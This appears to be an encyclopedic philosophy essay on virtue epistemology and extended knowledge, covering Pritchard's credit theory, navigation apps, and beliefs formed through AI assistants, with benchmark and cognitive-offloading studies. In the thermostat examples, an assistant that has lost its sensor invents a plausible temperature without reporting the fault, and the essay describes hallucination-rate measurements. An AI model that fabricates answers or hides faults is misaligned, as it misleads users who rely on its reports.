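Lars uses an unfamiliar app on a borrowed phone to find the station. He has no idea whether the app is any good, and would have believed it even if it had placed the station somewhere absurd. His belief is safe because the app is excellent and is the only map app on the phone. But on Pritchard's theory he doesn't know where the station is, because the app isn't integrated with the rest of his thinking and he has no reason to trust it. Unlike the readings on Temp's thermometer, the app's directions depend on where things are, so Lars lacks knowledge only because his own ability explains so little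 of why his belief is true.

The verdict is clear only if Lars is this gullible. Most people who try a new app know that such apps usually work, and they would notice an absurd instruction, which makes them more like Jenny. Credit isn't enough to give Nadia and Owen knowledge either. If the app had very nearly installed a corrupted map that morning, their beliefs would be unsafe and neither would know the way.

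Real drivers may mostly resemble Owen. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller studied how people navigate by phone, in a chapter described in NDPR's review of *Extended Epistemology* (2018). They argue that this use fails Clark's condition of automatic trust, because drivers are responsible for checking the phone's directions, especially when the stakes are high. This doesn't rule Nadia out, since integration as Pritchard understands it includes correcting the device when it conflicts with what she sees. But it suggests that drivers as fluent as Nadia are rarer than the popularity of phones implies.

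Some philosophers doubt that integration earns credit. In an example by Kenneth Aizawa from the same volume, Opie studies hard and scores 92 in an exam, while Otis never goes to class and gets the same score by secretly reading the answers from notecards. When the professor confronts Otis, he argues that his cards meet Clark's conditions, but she fails him anyway. NDPR's reviewer replies that credit may work differently in education. The professor's decision may well reflect the exam's purpose rather than what Otis knew. Ben Kotzee's objection is harder to answer. He thinks students deserve credit for learning to use a technology correctly, regardless of how thoroughly they have integrated it. On that view, Nadia and Owen earn their credit in the same way.

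### Epistemic dependence

In 2010 Pritchard explained somewhat differently how people can know things through devices. According to Wray's *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* (2018), the 2010 account made a belief creditable to someone only if it was attributable to their cognitive ability and they took responsibility for it. Pritchard also relied on epistemic dependence, the idea that knowledge can depend significantly on factors outside the person's cognitive agency. Broncano-Berrocal explains in *Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Ability* that this dependence can help a person, as it does Jenny, who relies on her informant, or harm them, as it does Barney, who is surrounded by façades.

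In note 10 of *Extended virtue epistemology*, Pritchard says he used to think that epistemic dependence was very important for understanding how extended knowledge is possible. He now thinks that it gives a reason to reject the view that knowledge comes only from processes inside the person, but that this reason is independent of extended cognition. Accepting dependence makes extended knowledge easier to defend, but doesn't explain how it is possible.

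This seems right. If the app is part of Nadia's ability, then her success doesn't depend on something outside her agency the way Jenny's does. Dependence also better explains how Owen can know the way even though the app contributed most to his success. However, Pritchard doesn't use the notion of dependence entirely consistently. In the neuromedia paper, from the same year, he still describes people with extended knowledge as epistemically dependent on their technology, because they would be much worse off if it failed.

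In *Degrees of Epistemic Dependence*, Clemente (2021) asks how far knowledge can depend on outside factors. Clemente discusses this in connection with epistemic situationism, a challenge to virtue epistemology based on psychological research into how situations influence people's thinking. Pritchard responded to the challenge by arguing that knowledge may depend partly on such influences. Clemente points out that this lowers the amount of agency that knowledge requires, and that we then need a way to tell which influenced beliefs still count as knowledge. Clemente proposes treating dependence as a matter of degree and looking for the right amount, a kind of Aristotelian mean, which should fit the psychological findings and preserve virtue epistemology's appeal as an account of how people ought to think.

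A scale of this kind would put Lars at one end and Owen some way from him, but it is less clear how the scale would determine where knowledge starts. Aristotle's mean isn't an arithmetical midpoint, so finding it takes judgment about particular cases, and people disagree about the cases near the boundary.

### Why Pritchard thinks intellectual virtues cannot be extended

An intellectual virtue, such as conscientiousness or open-mindedness, is an acquired, reflective character trait driven by a desire for truth. A person can have an ability without that desire, like Pritchard's lawyer who reasons brilliantly for the prosecution but doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty. Virtues also guide how people use their abilities. Watson has good eyesight and can see the open window and the revolver on the mantelpiece. Sherlock Holmes sees the same room, but because he is observant, he looks for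 what matters and works out that someone has faked the murder scene. Technology could extend Watson's eyesight, but Pritchard doesn't see how it could extend Holmes's virtue. When Holmes uses a magnifying glass, he decides what to examine with it.

In *Extended virtue epistemology*, he develops the argument with an imaginary device that questions its user whenever she shows signs of jumping to a conclusion:

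1. Over time she uses the device so fluently that it becomes integrated with her thinking. She now has an extended ability to catch her own hasty judgments.
2. This isn't yet a virtue. It may be a mere habit, which she could have without caring about the truth.
3. To turn it into a virtue, she has to want the truth and consciously endorse the trait. She therefore forms a reasoned view of why the device helps her.
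4. She now uses the device because she has assured herself that it serves her aims. Her use is no longer unreflective, as her use of memory is, so the device is an instrument again.
5. The credit for her virtuous thinking therefore goes to her unextended character.

The argument leaves room for technology to help develop character. Pritchard took part in a prison education project that combined an offline version of an online philosophy course with group discussions. In the neuromedia paper, he reports that over a couple of months the prisoners became better at explaining their reasoning and persisted longer with hard problems. He claims only that they acquired skills that virtue requires, not that they became virtuous. In *Extended cognition and humility*, he also sees no barrier in principle to extended processes helping someone develop humility.

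Pritchard explains why the limit matters by imagining a child whose wearable device gives her immediate access to reliable information, and who uses it as naturally as her own memory. She has extended knowledge of a huge range of facts, but she never questions what she receives or uses it to investigate anything. Pritchard thinks an education system that produced this result would be seriously deficient, however much the child knew.

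She may not know all this, because integration is supposed to include correction when sources conflict, and a child who never questions anything may not correct anything either. Pritchard could answer that correction need not be deliberate. In his chapter in the 2018 volume, a child sees through night-vision glasses and knows what is in front of her, though she doesn't reflect on the glasses. She would presumably stop and feel her way if she bumped into something they hadn't shown. The child with instant facts must correct her information in a similar way, or she is no better off than Lars.

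### Does endorsing a device make it an instrument again?

Step 4 is the weakest part of Pritchard's argument. People also reflect on their own faculties. Someone may notice that she is good at remembering faces and bad at remembering dates, and rely on her memory accordingly, but this doesn't turn her memory into an instrument. By the parity principle, she should also be able to think carefully about a device, decide to trust it, and then use it fluently for years. Pritchard might say that a virtue requires reflection during use, not just beforehand. But even conscientious people don't reflect on each memory as it comes.

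Schwengerer's *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind* starts from a conflict much like Pritchard's. Its example is Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory. When visitors mention a historical event, he searches for it on Google and repeats what he reads on the first website. His phone meets Clark's conditions for extending the mind as well as Otto's notebook does, but he isn't intellectually virtuous, because a careful person doesn't accept search results automatically. If extension is all or nothing, Gotto can't have both intellectual virtue and an extended mind.

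Schwengerer avoids the choice by treating integration as a matter of degree, measured on eight dimensions that Richard Heersmink proposed. These include how often the person uses the device, how long the relationship lasts, how much they trust it and how effortlessly they use it. Sgotto has the same job and the same poor memory as Gotto, but he compares several results and judges which site to believe. He therefore scores low on trust and effortlessness, but he uses the web constantly and can do things with it that he couldn't do alone. So he is both virtuous and partly extended.

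If this is right, reflection makes a device less integrated without making it a mere instrument. Pritchard can reply that Sgotto scores low on the dimensions that matter, since fluent, unreflective use is what made the device comparable to memory. Even if Sgotto's searching is partly extended, it doesn't follow that his carefulness is. According to NDPR's reviewer, however, Heather Battaly's contribution to the 2018 volume sees no reason why some extended processes couldn't count as virtues of character, though she worries that many are too short-lived.

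Schwengerer's explanation of why the web needs scrutiny is a bigger problem for Pritchard. Anyone can quickly write a false address in Otto's notebook, and websites are also easy to manipulate, whereas planting a false memory takes work. So a careful person should check the web more than her memory, but the reason is how easily the web can be manipulated, not anything about reflection. If a device were as hard to tamper with as memory, a careful person could apparently trust it as automatically as she trusts her memory, and endorsing it wouldn't have to change how she used it.

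The move from step 4 to step 5 is also open to question. Pritchard assumes that if the device is only an instrument, the credit must go to the person's unextended character. In *Defending virtue epistemology*, Walker Page (2017) proposes that in some cases, including Morris's and Vaesen's, the success is attributable to the abilities of an information system that the knower belongs to. The person is still the one who knows, and the device need not be part of their mind. Page compares this to a woman who orders a trained dog to attack people. The attack is attributable to both of them, but only she is to blame. On this view, the user in Pritchard's example could endorse her device, treat it as an instrument and still share the credit with it.

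Page defends strong virtue epistemology but drops the assumption that the ability must be the knower's own. Kallestrup and Pritchard had called a similar suggestion "radical" and contrary to the theory's spirit. Page replies that the theory's defenders have usually focused on individuals, but that nothing in the theory requires this. The proposal faces a familiar difficulty because the person must make an "adequate" contribution to the system, and Page leaves a full account of adequacy for later. Greco objected that small children sometimes know things although they contribute very little. Page suspects that adequacy depends on the social setting and its norms. If so, whether the child with instant facts knows them would depend partly on what other people may reasonably expect of a child with such a device.

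## Credit for beliefs formed through AI assistants (2024 to 2026)

Nadia's navigation app only gives directions, and she can check them against the street in front of her. People ask an AI assistant almost anything, usually because they don't know the answer, so they have much less to check it against. This makes it harder to tell how much credit they deserve for a correct belief. It also makes the belief's safety less certain, because assistants sometimes give fluent answers with no basis.

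### Four people ask how warm the room is

Suppose four people each ask a home assistant how warm the living room is. Each gets the answer "20 degrees", believes it, and is right. The verdicts below are based on Pritchard's 2012 definition but are not his own.

Mira's assistant reads a working sensor. She has occasionally compared its readings with a thermometer, and would doubt it if it reported 30 degrees in a cold house. Jonas is just as careful, but his assistant has lost its connection to the sensor. It produces a plausible figure that happens to be correct, without reporting the fault. Elif's assistant displays a random temperature, then heats or cools the room to match, implausibly fast, before she has finished reading. Piet's assistant has a working sensor and is never wrong, but he would have believed it even if it had reported 90 degrees.

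| Who asks | Is the belief safe? | Credit due to the user's ability | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, attentive, with a reliable assistant | Yes | A significant share | Yes |
| Jonas, whose assistant guesses right | No | Little | No |
| Elif, whose assistant makes its random answer true | Yes | None, if Pritchard is right about Temp | No |
| Piet, who would accept any answer | Yes | Very little | Probably not |

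Jonas does only what Mira does. He lacks knowledge because the invented figure could easily have been 18 or 23, and he would have believed that too.

Elif is in Temp's position, with software in place of the hidden helper. Her case is less far-fetched than Temp's, since assistants already control heating and calendars. If Elif found out that the assistant always brings the room to the temperature it displays, she would know how warm the room is, much as someone who sets a thermostat to 20 and trusts the boiler does. The assistant would still be adjusting the room to match the display, so the direction of fit can't be the whole problem. The difference is that her own understanding would now explain why she was right.

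The verdict on Piet depends on which version of Pritchard's theory one applies. Naeem and Hauser (2024) point out in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that Pritchard's 2010 account allowed a passive kind of integration, in which a process becomes part of someone's abilities simply because they have used it for a long time and it has given them true beliefs. Pritchard also required the person to notice if any of those beliefs turned out to be problematic. After enough years, Piet might just qualify under this account. In later work, Pritchard favours an active kind of integration that requires sensitivity to the process going wrong, which Piet lacks.

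The word "significant" is harder to apply to users between Mira and Piet, where most real users fall. Naeem and Hauser describe Faiza, who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She isn't an expert, but she knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they live directly on sunlight. She would probably accept that they eat certain rocks. Naeem and Hauser think that such rough knowledge is rarely enough for integration. But Jenny can't do much better when she asks a stranger for directions. If her discretion earns her a significant share of the credit, it is hard to see why Faiza's doesn't. One could reply that Jenny has a lifetime's experience of when people are unreliable, whereas Faiza may have little idea of when chatbots are. This difference seems relevant, but the definition doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

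### How often models guess

Jonas's problem is common enough that people measure something close to it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

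The rates vary widely. On one of Artificial Analysis's leaderboards, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent, and the next two models had 12 and 13 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 per cent, and an overall score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 got about 24 per cent of the questions wrong and declined about 9 per cent, so it guessed on roughly 70 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

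This bears on safety because a model that guesses when it lacks the information will sometimes guess right, and anyone who believes one of those correct guesses is in the same position as Jonas. A model that usually declines to answer in such cases puts fewer people in that position.

But the rate doesn't measure how many true beliefs are unsafe, partly because it leaves out lucky guesses, which the test counts as correct answers. It is also easy to misread, because two models with the same rate can differ greatly in how many of their answers are false, depending on their accuracy. For example, two models asked 100 questions each could both have a rate of 50 per cent. If one answers 90 correctly, it gets 5 wrong and declines 5, so about 5 per cent of the answers it gives are false. If the other answers 40 correctly, it gets 30 wrong and declines 30, so about 43 per cent of the answers it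 gives are false.

A model's overall score also depends on which questions are included. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' overall scores fell although the models had not changed. Safety concerns a particular belief, so a model with a very low average score may still be entirely dependable about the boiling point of water. Asking the assistant the same question many times in slightly different words would come closer to testing whether the answer could easily have been false, though it would miss an error that the assistant makes every time.

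At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen applied the safety condition directly to AI and argued that many true beliefs based on AI fail it. He drew on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the classifier could have encountered such an image. If somebody is circulating them, a true belief based on the classifier may well be unsafe, but in a clinic where nobody has any reason to tamper with the scans, the error seems remote.

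### Pritchard on AI and intellectual character

Pritchard's own remarks on AI are mainly about intellectual character. In an interview with Aaron James, his department chair at UC Irvine, about AI and the value of a humanities education, Pritchard argued that people make themselves smarter with technology by using high-level "executive" abilities, such as the intellectual virtues, to coordinate how they hand over lower-level work. He concluded that people can't hand over the virtues themselves, because the virtues direct what people hand over.

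He also predicted that if students have AI produce their essays, their virtues will degrade over time, because they skip the reading, reasoning and arguing that develop them. James mentions the title of Pritchard's paper on the subject, *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*. Agentic AI systems carry out long tasks largely by themselves. This would explain why Pritchard treats AI as an exception, since an agent can plan the whole job, whereas a calculator leaves its user to decide what to calculate.

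Pritchard's argument about directing shows only that people can't delegate all of the directing, which is less than he wants. The head of a company decides what to delegate, but she can appoint a deputy to make most of those decisions. She must still make some choice herself, though it may be very small. Pritchard's older argument, that a virtue requires the person's own desire for truth, is stronger here because nobody can have an assistant want the truth on their behalf.

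The prediction needs separate support from psychology. Whether people can hand over a virtue or skill doesn't settle whether it would survive years of disuse.

Neither claim implies that people who rely on AI lack knowledge. According to *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the abstract of an April 2026 conference talk that draws on Pritchard's work, AI will become a seamless part of students' thinking, as natural to use as their own memory. The worry is that this fluency could harm students' character by giving them less reason to develop abilities of their own. But on Pritchard's theory, the same fluency would also earn them credit for the true beliefs AI gives them, because a properly integrated assistant is part of the student's ability.

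Character does affect credit in one way, because anyone who uses an assistant as an instrument depends on her own judgment for credit. If years of easy answers make Mira less careful, she will become like Piet and eventually stop knowing the temperature, even though her assistant is as good as ever.

### Does relying on AI weaken the virtues?

The abstract cites Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, for the claim that students' own abilities may degrade. They recruited 54 people from five universities in the Boston area and divided them into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), one used websites found through a search engine, and one had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay while a headset recorded electrical activity in the brain. Afterwards an interviewer asked them, among other things,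 to quote a sentence from what they had written.

In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting anything from their essays, compared with 2 in each of the other groups. The gap was smaller in later sessions, presumably because people expected the question. Four ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly in the second session and 6 in the third, compared with 2 in each of the other groups both times. Connectivity, a statistical measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is coupled, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

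The evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine ChatGPT users now wrote without tools, and nine people who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which they interpret as under-engagement. But according to their own summary, this group's connectivity was higher than the unaided writers' in their first session and lower than the peaks those writers reached later. A lack of practice could explain this, since the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment. Seven of them also quoted their new essays correctly, compared with one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT. This suggests that people remember sentences they composed themselves, whatever tools they used a month earlier.

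In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) note that the study's discussion section reverses this last result. They calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants, and they criticise the analysis of the brain data, which may have involved up to 1,000 statistical tests without a clear account of how the researchers chose them. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning. The people who used a search engine did as well at quoting as those without tools, so the results don't show that relying on technology in general does harm.

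None of these measures assesses conscientiousness or open-mindedness, which is a more basic gap for Pritchard's purposes. A student could forget every sentence of an essay and still care a great deal about whether its conclusion was true.

Other research gives better evidence that people lose skills. A 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, *Is AI making us stupid?*, describes an experiment in which high-school students practised new mathematics with or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those whose AI tool let them skip the work did better in practice but worse in a later test without it. Students whose AI tutor probed their understanding did no worse in the test. In another study, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before an AI detection tool was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of patients when working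 without the tool.

*PAUSE* (2026) summarises similar findings from a larger dataset of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and did worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained.

Cash and colleagues expect basic capacities such as working memory to be more resilient than skills, and they list AI's effect on people's dispositions towards thinking as an open question. Those dispositions are the closest thing in their review to Pritchard's virtues. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) comes slightly closer to his virtues, reporting that students did not automatically become more responsible users of AI as they advanced in their studies or gained experience with it. That is a reason to doubt that virtue will develop by itself, but it isn't evidence that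 AI destroys virtue people already have.

Andy Clark, who helped introduce the extended mind thesis, is more optimistic. According to *Cognitive Debt*, he argued in 2025 that people have always used tools to think, and noted that human Go players became more inventive after AI revealed new strategies. But Go players have strong reasons to study the machine's moves closely, and a student rushing to finish an essay may not. Virtues presumably need practice, as skills do, so Pritchard's prediction is plausible for people who let AI do all the work, though the direct evidence so far is about skills.

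### Integration, deference and Greco's four models

Naeem and Hauser defend the fluent use of AI against Michael Wheeler, who worried that people will absorb a system's errors once they stop noticing it. Their main example is Saira, who is blind and wears a device that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead. If the device fails to report a table she knows is in her kitchen, she notices the failure.

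She can acquire this alertness by learning how the device works, or by using it for so long that its output becomes connected to her other beliefs. Someone equally fluent with the device who wouldn't notice it failing may have extended her mind, but she hasn't integrated the device in the way responsible belief requires. Naeem and Hauser write about responsibility, but in Pritchard's terms, Saira gets the credit on their view, much as Nadia does on his.

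They recommend reserving expert systems for experts, because a cardiologist will notice when a surgical AI suggests cutting the wrong vein. They also want designers to make systems fail conspicuously, as an assistant does when it declines to answer instead of guessing. A low guessing rate would therefore make people's beliefs safer and help them develop the alertness that earns credit.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how much weight a user should give to a system that is better than she is. He sets out the view that its output should replace her own reasons. The case for this view rests on track record. If a doctor is right about 80 per cent of scans and an AI system about 95 per cent, with independent errors and a yes-or-no answer for each scan, they will disagree on 23 scans in every hundred, and the system will be right about 19 of those. If the doctor follows her own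 opinion whenever they disagree, her accuracy stays at 80 per cent.

Lange nevertheless rejects total replacement. Users may assume that the output reflects everything they know when it doesn't, and an opaque system gives them no reasons to put in place of their own. He instead treats the output as one weighty reason among others. On his view, the user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside its tested domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the output plausibly doesn't reflect. In those cases she should withhold or reconsider her trust.

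In practice, the last step brings Lange's view closer to total replacement than it sounds. On both views, the doctor accepts the system's verdict when none of the exceptions applies. On Lange's view she also stays ready to notice an exception, and her credit would have to come from that. This is more than Piet contributes, and probably more than Jenny does. Even a doctor who let the system replace her reasons would do better than Piet if she had first established that it was more reliable than she was. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the conditions for this sort of deference, though some narrow, well-tested medical imaging tools come close.

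John Greco, whose credit view Lackey attacked, presented four models of how people come to know things from generative AI at the UC Irvine conference in February 2026. His abstract leaves open who gets the credit, but the earlier debates suggest an answer for each model:

- If the AI is an external instrument, the user earns credit by judging well when and how to use it, like Owen with his navigation app.
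- If it is an artificial agent, believing it resembles believing a person, so most of the credit goes to the AI and the user keeps a share for her discretion, like Jenny.
- If it is part of an extended agent, its work counts as the user's own, as with Nadia.
- If the AI and the user belong to a group agent, the success belongs to the group, and the user's share depends on what she contributed to it.

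The artificial agent model is the most controversial of these. Another speaker, Yunlong Cao, argued that we have no good reason to attribute mental properties to computers, because their algorithms already explain what they do. If so, it may be odd to give an assistant any credit. But the user wouldn't necessarily deserve more credit as a result. Temp's broken thermometer, for example, deserves no credit, and Temp doesn't gain any because of that.

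Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. Different models may also suit different uses of the same technology. A historian who has an AI assistant transcribe a letter and checks the result against the original is using the assistant as an instrument. If she then asks it what scholars think of the letter and accepts the answer, she is relying on it much as Jenny relies on the passer-by, and her share of the credit is smaller.
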